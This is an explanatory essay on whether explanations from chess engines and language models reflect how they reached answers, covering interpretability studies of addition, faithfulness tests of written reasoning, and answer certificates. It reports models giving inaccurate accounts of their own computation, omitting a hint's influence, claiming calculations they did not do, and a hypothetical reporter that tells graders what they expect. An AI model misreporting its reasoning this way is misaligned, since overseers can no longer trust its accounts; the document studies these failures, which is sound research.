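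A motif should hold in the first group and fail in the other two. Its generalization score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the example positions, but it also held in a nearby negative, so it had little to do with why Black stood better.

When asked directly for motifs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored only 0.031 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.062. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of motifs over 100 rounds. Their method, BinProp, keeps a motif if it holds more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and doesn't largely repeat another. To explain a move, BinProp picks motifs from the library that fit the example positions. The method raised Fable 5's score to 0.296 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.205. All eight models improved, and they also improved in Go.

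These scores are still low. A program that tossed a coin for every position would average about 0.35, since each accuracy would be around 0.5 and the lowest of the three would be somewhat less. Real motifs can score lower than coin tossing because they often fail on a whole group at once. The results show that BinProp finds better motifs than direct prompting, but not that a typical motif is reliable.

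Press and Golubev also scored plans that Fable 5 wrote using an adapted version of Cui and colleagues' method. These averaged 0.024, slightly below direct prompting, although such plans had helped players solve puzzles. The two tests measure different things because a plan lists moves to play from one position, while a motif has to describe what good positions have in common several moves later.

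### Asking strong players which they prefer

Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, so there may be no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. The players judged prose that a language model had polished, whereas the generalization score applies to the motif's code.

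The preference for LLAMIA was stronger. Twelve skilled players made 180 judgements and preferred its commentary to the text-only version's in 72.2% of them. Its lead was larger on insight than on accuracy. But a reader can find a comment insightful without knowing whether it is true. In the SameGame study, for example, people gave good ratings to a deceptive explanation.

### One line and three descriptions

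One of the students' puzzles shows how these tests can disagree. White's queen captures a knight on d5, and Black's queen recaptures. White's own knight then gives check from c7 and attacks the black queen at the same time, so White wins the queen back and ends up a knight ahead. Here are three possible descriptions, with the result that each would probably get:

| Description | Accurate about the board? | Enough to play the line? | Separates good later positions from bad? |
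|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the pawn on d5 with your queen. If Black's queen recaptures, check with your knight on c7 and then take the queen." | No | Yes | No |
| "White's queen can capture the knight on d5, and Black's queen can recapture." | Yes | No | No |
| "White comes out ahead in material." | Yes | No | Yes |

The first description calls the knight on d5 a pawn, but the squares are right, so a reader looking at the board could still play every move. o3's description of this puzzle made the same mistake. It also stated that White would be "a full queen ahead" if Black defended the queen, although Black could presumably recapture after White took it. The second description is true, but it makes a winning move look like a blunder. The third names a lasting advantage without explaining how to get it.

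### Why a good score leaves the process open

If Stockfish chose the queen capture by searching and Leela chose it with its search switched off, a description of the capture would get the same score for both programs on all four tests, because the tests depend only on the text, its readers and positions on the board. A good score can support the claim that the move is good for the stated reason, but it can't show that either program chose the move for that reason.

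Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. They applied their motifs to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three that hold after that move but not after the three alternatives that KataGo ranked highest. These motifs may help a Go player appreciate the move, but they aren't evidence of how AlphaGo found it, because they come from a library built with KataGo's evaluations.

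Someone could test a process account of the queen capture by removing the knight check on c7 from the moves Stockfish may consider and running the search again. If Stockfish no longer chose the capture, it would be accurate to say that the choice depended on the knight check.

### When a justification is enough

A chess player might reply that an explanation only needs to justify the move. A reason that is true of the position can help someone play better whether or not the engine used it, and human teachers often explain other people's moves this way. This is a good reply when there is independent evidence that the move is strong and the reader can check the reason. Both conditions usually hold for a player studying Stockfish's choices at home.

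The reply doesn't help someone who has to decide when to trust the program. Leela's network finds some sacrifices but drops others in its last layers. A sound justification for a sacrifice it played doesn't show which others it will miss.

Players also need to be more careful when the same model supplies both the move and the reasons. About a third of the lines that QUEEN predicted contained a mistake, and a fluent explanation is not independent evidence that a line is sound. A player can check the line with Stockfish before studying the explanation.

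## Checking a language model's account of how it reached an answer

A language model asked how it reached an answer usually gives a clear and sensible reply. Users cannot see the computation behind the answer, so they cannot check the reply against it the way readers can check a chess commentary against the board. Addition is a good test case because most people learn the same method at school and several research groups have studied what models do instead.

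### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku runs two computations in parallel when it has to add 36 and 59 and give the answer immediately. One estimates the size of the sum: features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

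This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. The model can therefore add exactly even though one of its two paths is approximate.

The researchers also asked the model for the sum in a conversation, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. When they traced how it had computed the sum in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

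The reply is a sound justification, since anyone who follows its steps will get 95, but it is only partly right about how the model reached the answer. The model did combine the 6 with the 9, but the researchers found no step that carries a 1, and the reply leaves out the estimate that determined the tens digit. Their method reproduces the network's computation imperfectly, so it could have missed a small carrying step. The evidence for the two paths they did find is stronger, because changing the features involved changes the output.

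### Other descriptions of arithmetic

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models store numbers. In three open models, they found that the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly on a helix. The activations contain a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, and four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle that repeats every T, the number a sits at an angle of

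360° × a / T.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as when a clock hand at 9 moves five hours and reaches 2. On the circle of 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in activations rebuilt from nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle. In GPT-J, the rebuilt activations raised the right answer's score by up to 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real ones. They also identified which layers build the position of the sum and which turn it into an answer. They suspect that the layers add the angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate that calculation.

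Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, although they studied two of the same models. They looked at single neurons, the smallest units of a network. One neuron in Llama3-8B activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, until it has the highest total.

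The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into heuristics like these. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, there was no shortage of relevant neurons, but they contributed slightly less to the right answer. The model doesn't seem to have left out a particular step, as a child does when forgetting to carry.

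Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that one group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers, days and months, using the same circles for all three. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. When the researchers changed the sum on all the circles at once, the month in the answer changed too. They had to make the circles many times larger than normal, so the test shows that these neurons can determine the answer, but not how much they usually contribute.

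In all of these descriptions, the model works out several partial facts about the sum in parallel and picks the number that fits them best. None of them includes carrying. Anthropic's last-digit path does the same job as the circle of 10, and its estimate does roughly the job of the line and the circle of 100. A neuron that is active for results from 150 to 180 could be responding to one stretch of a large circle. So much of the disagreement may be about how to describe the same computation.

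The researchers disagree about whether the parts amount to one method. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the clock method an algorithm, though they accept that it may be one of several that work together. Their helix accounts for less of the computation in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as one part of a more complex mechanism made up of many unrelated rules. Anthropic also found features that the circles do not describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. An explainer can say with some confidence that these models combine partial results, but it is too early to say that they all use the clock method, or that Claude does.

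### Why training favours the expected account

Anthropic suggests that Claude replied this way because a model learns to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. The model has to learn to do addition without such a guide, because its training text contains the answers to sums but not the computation a neural network would need to produce them. This training doesn't require the model's explanation to match the way it adds.

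Rewarding explanations that people find convincing might not help. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could become a direct translator, which answers according to what the AI has worked out, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

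Both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward as long as people judge the training cases correctly. Their answers differ when people are mistaken, for example when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the training data includes such a case, the person grading it will believe the picture, so the human simulator earns the higher reward.

Suppose a person grades a model's explanations of how it added 36 and 59. They can check that the answer is 95, but they cannot see the model's computation. An explanation that mentions carrying will seem right to them, while "I estimated about 92 and knew the last digit was 5" may look like a lucky guess. They could then give the second explanation a lower grade, even though it is the true one and the first is false.

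This argument shows only what a reward cannot rule out. Claude may or may not be simulating a human judge, since imitating schoolbooks would produce the same reply. More careful graders would probably not solve the problem if they still could not see the computation. A reward based on measurements of the model would avoid it, at least for questions that researchers can settle by measurement.

### Reasoning written before the answer

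Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a later explanation, this text can be part of the computation that produces the answer, because the model reads its own words as it continues. If it writes "carry the 1", the next digit may depend on that 1. Someone could test this by changing the text to "carry the 0", letting the model continue, and checking whether the next digit changes.

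Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning in Claude's written steps, though a reader would see an ordinary derivation in each case. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched Claude's internal activity, which included features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If they also gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

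Researchers can also test a model's stated reasoning without looking inside the model, by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is there, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful account should mention it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

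Those figures describe models from early 2025 and are hard to update. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that hints sway stronger models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. It also quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A newer model that seldom hides a hint's influence may be reporting its reasons more fully, or hints may rarely affect its answers. Counting only the cases where a hint changed the answer separates these possibilities, but there may be too few such cases to give a reliable percentage.

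### A trace that looks like a search

Written reasoning often resembles the record of a search. It lists possibilities, abandons some of them and settles on one. Kaya Stechly and colleagues, in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), tested whether a model has to be following the search that its text describes. They used A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* keeps a list of the places it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest value of

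f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of every step that A* took to solve it, and the solution. Since the rules of A* are exact, a program could check each trace that a trained model produced.

Learning from A* traces as well as solutions helped models solve more mazes than learning from solutions alone. But the models trained on traces sometimes found a correct route after writing a trace that broke the rules of A*.

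The researchers then trained other models on data that paired each maze with the trace of a search through a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces. In some tests they did better, including on kinds of maze that had not appeared in training.

A trace that has nothing to do with the maze cannot be a record of how the model solved it. The extra text may help in other ways, such as by giving the network more steps of computation before it outputs a route. Even a trace that follows every rule of A* may not explain the answer, since the model could have found the route by another method while writing the trace.

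The experiment shows that text can look exactly like a search without recording one, so its appearance is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. It does not show that the written reasoning of large models is useless. The experiment used small models that learned to imitate a fixed format, while large reasoning models also learn from whether their answers are right, which might favour written steps that help them reach the right answer.

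### Explanations that help predict behaviour

So far the evidence suggests treating a model's explanations with suspicion, but they are not worthless. Mayne and colleagues tested whether they help an observer to predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Five other language models then predict what it will decide about another patient, who differs in at most two details. They make one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after reading it. The score is

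(A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the proportion of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 70% to 78%, they have provided 8 of the 30 percentage points still available, and the score is 27%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped in every case, with scores from 11% to 37%. Perfect scores were impossible because models do not always answer the same question the same way, but this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers checked.

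Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

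A plausible explanation might help observers even if it came from a different model. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher for all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of others. A model with no access to the first model's computation could therefore provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what observers learned probably came from good guesses about which details would affect any competent model's answer.

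A false account can also score well on this kind of test. Claude's account of carrying and the two-path account both predict that it will answer 48 + 27 with 75. When a model is reliably right, any correct method predicts its answers, so a test to separate the two accounts has to examine the model's mistakes or what happens inside it.

### Training models to explain themselves

Better explanations may require training on measured facts about the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for several kinds of question. For one kind, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result in words, such as whether the answer would change and what it would become.

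The trained copy was completely right in 83.4% of new cases, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for Qwen without it. About half of the answers depended on the hint, but the untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases. This training avoids the problem of the human simulator because the reward depends on what happened when the researchers removed the hint, whether or not a person would have expected it.

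Qwen's advantage over Llama is evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. But Qwen may not need to inspect its own computation to have this advantage. A copy of Qwen can answer the question as if the hint were absent, and will usually give the answer that Qwen would have given. Llama cannot do this as well because it has different knowledge.

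In another test, the team changed some of Qwen's activations and trained models to predict the effect on its output. Qwen was right in 64.0% of cases and Llama in 54.1%. In a third test, models had to describe what various features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. The closely related Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse. The gap between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 was widest when they had to describe all the activations at one point in the network instead of a single feature. The larger model scored at most 34 out of 100, against 50 for the smaller one. Accuracy seems to depend on having activations similar to those being described, so "self-knowledge" may be too strong a term.

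Training on measurements does not always work well. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked models to classify a text and name the one word that mattered most. An explanation passed if hiding that word changed the classification. In two other types of explanation, the model itself hid or replaced the word. The researchers hid each word in turn to find the influential ones, then trained the models on explanations built from those words.

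On a task about the sentiment of short messages, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming a word and from 30% to 60% for replacing one. The 60% was the only result above 50% in the main tests with one word, and a few pass rates fell. However, a failed test does not prove that an explanation was false. In "I hate this awful weather", either "hate" or "awful" may be enough for the model to judge the message negative, in which case hiding one of them changes nothing. Even explanations built from the most influential words passed only 30–44% of the time in the sample checked.

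### When the model changes after training

Developers keep training their models, so an accurate explanation of a model's behaviour may become outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints and other cues affected its answers, using records of its behaviour from before the training. A second part of the training discouraged changes in its behaviour, but it still changed somewhat.

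Surprisingly, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour described in its training data. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations agreed with the new one 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements of personal stories and 63% for refusals of requests. When the researchers left out the part that discouraged change, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

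To find out why, they patched activations at many points in the network and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects were strongly correlated (r = 0.89), compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the second part. This suggests that the explanation partly reuses the computation that produced the answer. A faithful account would need to do this, and Claude's reply about addition does not seem to.

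The explanations also stayed largely accurate when the researchers trained the model on other material at the same time. In one test, they taught it answers to questions made of nonsense words, without explanations. It then correctly explained how hints affected its answers to 90.5% of those questions and 79.8% of similar ones it had never seen.

These results are good, but each model learned to report the effect of only one kind of cue. Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader training would work as well. Reporting that a hint changed an answer is also much simpler than describing how the network used the hint. A model could learn to report every such effect correctly and still explain its addition as the method taught in school.

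### Evidence against privileged access

Other studies have looked for privileged access in models without special training and failed to find it. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked each model questions such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, and measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. They found no evidence of this.

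This fits the poor results of untrained Qwen and doesn't contradict the gains from training. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage, though a small one, in models not trained for the purpose. The question is far from settled, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how neural networks work, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses. For now, the assumption that a model should know how it reached its answer is a weak reason to believe a particular explanation, especially if nobody has trained the model to match measurements of the kind of claim it is making.

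### Testing an account by what it predicts

An account that describes a real process has consequences that a false one lacks. The test is to work out those consequences before looking at the result:

1. Divide the account into separate claims about what the system did.
2. Write down another account that would lead to the same answer.
3. Find a change to the input, or to the system's internal state, for which the two accounts predict different results.
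4. Make that change in many cases. Make unrelated changes of similar size too, to see how easily the answer changes anyway.
5. Keep the claims whose predictions held, and drop or relabel the rest.

For 36 + 59, one account is that the model carried the 1. The other is that it combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5. Three changes would separate them:

| Change | If the model carries | If it combines an estimate and a last digit |
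|---|---|---|
| Replace the internal signal for "6 + 9" with the one for "1 + 2" | 83 | 93 |
| Replace the estimate "near 92" with "near 62" | 95 | 65 |
| Collect mistakes on sums without a carry, such as 32 + 47 = 79 | Few are wrong by exactly 10 | Many are wrong by exactly 10, such as 69 or 89 |

In the first row, 1 and 2 make 3 with nothing to carry, so a model that carries would add only 3 and 5 for the tens. A model that uses an estimate would still give a number near 92, but one that ends in 3. The second change should make no difference to a model that carries, because it doesn't use an estimate.

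It is easy to choose a change that doesn't test whether the model's account is true. Anthropic's researchers found Claude using the same addition features to complete a citation, where it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year 1995. When they replaced the features for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9", the year changed to 1998. This confirms that the features determine the last digit, but it doesn't show whether Claude carried the 1. Both sums leave a 1 to carry, so a model that carried would also have produced 1998.

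The third test needs no access to the model's internal state, but it does need the model to make mistakes. A good model rarely makes them with two-digit numbers but may do so with longer ones. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare sums such as 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry has to pass through four digits. One such sum was enough to show that the network did not carry reliably, although ordinary sums would have supported the claim that it carries as people do.

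On the present evidence, an accurate account of Claude's answer would be: "The model estimated the sum and separately worked out its last digit. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to check the result, but there is no sign that the model did it."

Most users can change only what they type, but they can remove a hint, a name or a patient's age and see whether the answer changes. This can't confirm an account of how the model reached its answer, but it can confirm or refute the claim that a particular detail made the difference, which is the claim that matters most in many decisions about people.

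## Verifying an answer whose discovery cannot be followed

Adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 proves that the sum is 95, whether or not Claude used that method. Other answers can also be checked quickly, even when finding them took billions of steps. Someone who only needs to know that such an answer is right doesn't need an explanation of how it was found.

### Answers that come with a proof

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that output a certificate with each answer, so that anyone can check the answer without following how the program found it. A second program, the checker, reads the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects them. The checker should be simple enough to trust, and users should be able to understand why a valid certificate proves the answer correct.

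Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to this idea through a bug in their software library, LEDA. The library could test whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing, using a method that had a sound mathematical proof. But in 1993 a researcher sent them a network that LEDA had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it. They needed several days to find the mistake in the code. When later versions find that a network can't be drawn without crossings, they also show a part of it that has one of two forbidden shapes. A theorem guarantees that every such network contains one of these shapes, but users don't need to know the theorem, only to see why that part can't be drawn without a crossing.

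Finding the cheapest route is a good example of how a certificate works. Suppose the hospital robot has to travel from the pharmacy to a ward along one-way corridors that meet at junctions A, B and C. Its planner recommends going through B, A and C, in that order, at a total cost of 10. It also gives each place a label p: 0 for the pharmacy, 2 for B, 3 for A, 8 for C and 10 for the ward. The checker confirms that the pharmacy's label is 0 and that every corridor from a place u to a place v satisfies

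p(v) ≤ p(u) + c(u, v),

where c(u, v) is the cost of the corridor:

| Corridor | Cost | Label at its start plus cost | Label at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy to A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Pharmacy to B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B to A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A to C | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B to C | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| A to ward | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| C to ward | 2 | 10 | 10 |

No number in the last column is larger than the one beside it, so moving along a corridor never raises the label by more than the corridor costs. Every route to the ward raises the label from 0 to 10, so it costs at least 10. The recommended route costs exactly 10, so no route is cheaper.

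This proof holds whether the planner compared every route, used a neural network or guessed. Wrong labels also cannot make a bad route look optimal. If the ward's label were 11, the corridor from C would fail the test. If every label were 0, every corridor would pass, but the labels would prove only that no route has a total below 0.

McConnell and colleagues add the condition that each place except the start must have an incoming corridor for which the two sides are equal. This makes every label exact if all costs are positive. Rizkallah (2025), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of the Single-Source Shortest Path Problem*, gives a computer-checked proof that a similar set of conditions has only one solution.

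A nurse can also use the labels to answer a contrastive question, such as why the robot doesn't go from the pharmacy to A and straight on to the ward. The first corridor has length 4 but raises the label by only 3, and the second has length 8 but raises it by only 7. These two differences of 1 add up, so this route is 2 longer than the best one.

Checking can also take far less work than searching. A building with 20 successive choices between two corridors has over a million routes, but only 40 corridors to check. Not every problem has such a convenient certificate. For the tour of 20 wards, where the nurse had to trust that no better order existed, nobody knows a type of certificate that is always short.

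### Proving that no plan exists

Anyone can check a plan by working through its steps to see whether they reach the goal. A planner that reports that no plan exists has to supply other evidence. Eriksson (2019) describes a certificate consisting of a set of states that includes the initial state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of.

Suppose a robot has to enter a locked ward, and the only key is inside. The certificate is the set of all states in which the robot is outside, the key is inside and the door is locked. The robot can't pick up the key from outside, unlock the door without the key, or enter while the door is locked. No other action changes any of these facts, so the robot can never get in. This certificate is also a good explanation, but for a larger task, describing the set may require a formula that only a computer can check.

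Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, extend the idea to costs. Their set contains pairs, each made up of a state and the cost of reaching it. To prove that no plan costs less than B, the certificate must establish that:

- the initial state with cost 0 is in the set
- every action leads from a pair in the set to another pair in the set
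- no goal state is in the set with a cost below B.

The corridor labels fit this pattern. The set contains every place v paired with any cost of at least p(v), and the test on each corridor establishes the second condition. Dold and colleagues modified A*, the search method from the maze experiments, to produce these certificates with little extra work. Other planning programs could produce them too, and the same checker would work for the certificates from all of these programs.

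*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) discusses two practical weaknesses of certificates for planning. In the worst case, a certificate that no plan exists grows exponentially with the size of the task. And when a program first translates the task into another form, the certificate applies to the original task only if the translation is correct.

### Proofs that nobody can read through

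When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a result that no person could check by hand. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them.

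The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and see that it holds. Nobody could do this for Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on something like an experiment. Paul Teller, in *Computer Proof* (1980), replied that surveyability helps people check a proof but is not part of what makes it a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that ordinary proofs also depend on calculations that mathematicians take on trust.

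Teller's reply seems right about whether the four-colour theorem is true, especially since Georges Gonthier had a general-purpose proof checker verify the whole argument in the 2000s. But the reply doesn't help a mathematician who wants to know why four colours are enough.

A more extreme case concerns colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove the first result, while the proof of the second took up about 200 terabytes.

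A separate program checked that proof, so there is little reason to doubt the result. But the proof doesn't show why colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at 9,000, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the proof itself. This proof and the certificate about the locked-in key both settle their questions, but only the certificate would satisfy someone who wanted to know why the answer is true.

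### A counterexample that took a day to verify and longer to understand

The Jacobian conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed locally, working back from an output to a unique nearby input. The conjecture, which dates back to 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map.

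On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient student could check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it the next day with the proof checker Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

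Finding the map looks much harder, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new. The map's three polynomials have at most 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) Brute force would be very unlikely to find a combination that works.

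Tao's post rebuilds the example from a more familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example, t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6 has the roots 1, 2 and 3, so three different pairs produce it:

- (t − 1) and (t² − 5t + 6)
- (t − 2) and (t² − 4t + 3)
- (t − 3) and (t² − 3t + 2).

Someone who knows only the cubic can't tell which pair of factors it came from, so the multiplication can be reversed only locally. If the linear factor was t − 1 and the cubic changes slightly, the new linear factor is the one whose root is still near 1. This works as long as the two factors have no root in common, which Tao guarantees with an equation. The same equation fixes the scale of the factors, which the cubic alone doesn't determine because doubling one factor and halving the other leaves it unchanged.

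A pair of factors has five coefficients. Tao's equation and one further condition on the cubic leave a three-dimensional set of pairs, as a map on three numbers requires. The last step is to show that this set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, so that polynomials in three free coordinates can describe every pair in it. This is true for one of the three possible types of condition. Tao proved it by calculation but called it a "miracle" and said he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

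The quick check had already shown that the conjecture was false. Tao's account also makes it unsurprising that the map sends three points to one, and leaves only one step unexplained. Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, later generalized that step by proving a criterion for when certain spaces are equivalent to ordinary space. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended the construction to every dimension above two. An explanation that leads to new results like these clearly conveys something that the formula alone does not.

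### An explanation is not the route to the answer

*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Van den Essen, 2026) reaches essentially the same map by a completely different route. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how a person could have found the example. The argument starts from the fact that no part of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. So a map with a constant, non-zero determinant must be a counterexample if one of its parts is such a product.

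Van den Essen takes x + x²y + x³z, which equals x(1 + xy + x²z), as the third part of the map. The other two parts have unknown coefficients. Requiring the determinant to be constant gives equations for these coefficients, and the simplest choice at each stage leads to a solution. However, van den Essen already knew Alpöge's map and had noticed that its third part was a product. The choices that look natural afterwards may not have looked promising before, and van den Essen at first thought even a similar extension was too much to hope for.

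Neither reconstruction describes how Claude Fable 5 found the map. Tao's starts with factors of cubics and van den Essen's with a product and some equations, but both arrive at the same map, so we cannot tell from the map which route the model took, if it took either. Van den Essen wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, apart from the use of AI. The human understanding also relied partly on AI. According to van Dobben de Bruyn, the first geometric explanation came from a comment Andy Jiang made a day after the announcement, and Jiang had also used AI to find that explanation.

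Some explanations cover only part of an answer. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that simple properties account for which terms appear in the map, but they do not explain its coefficients.

### What a proof checked in Lean establishes

Few results are as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample. For longer arguments, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer can check step by step. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

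Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous. If the statement covered only odd values of a, b and c, for instance, Lean would accept a one-line proof that the left side is always even and the right side odd.

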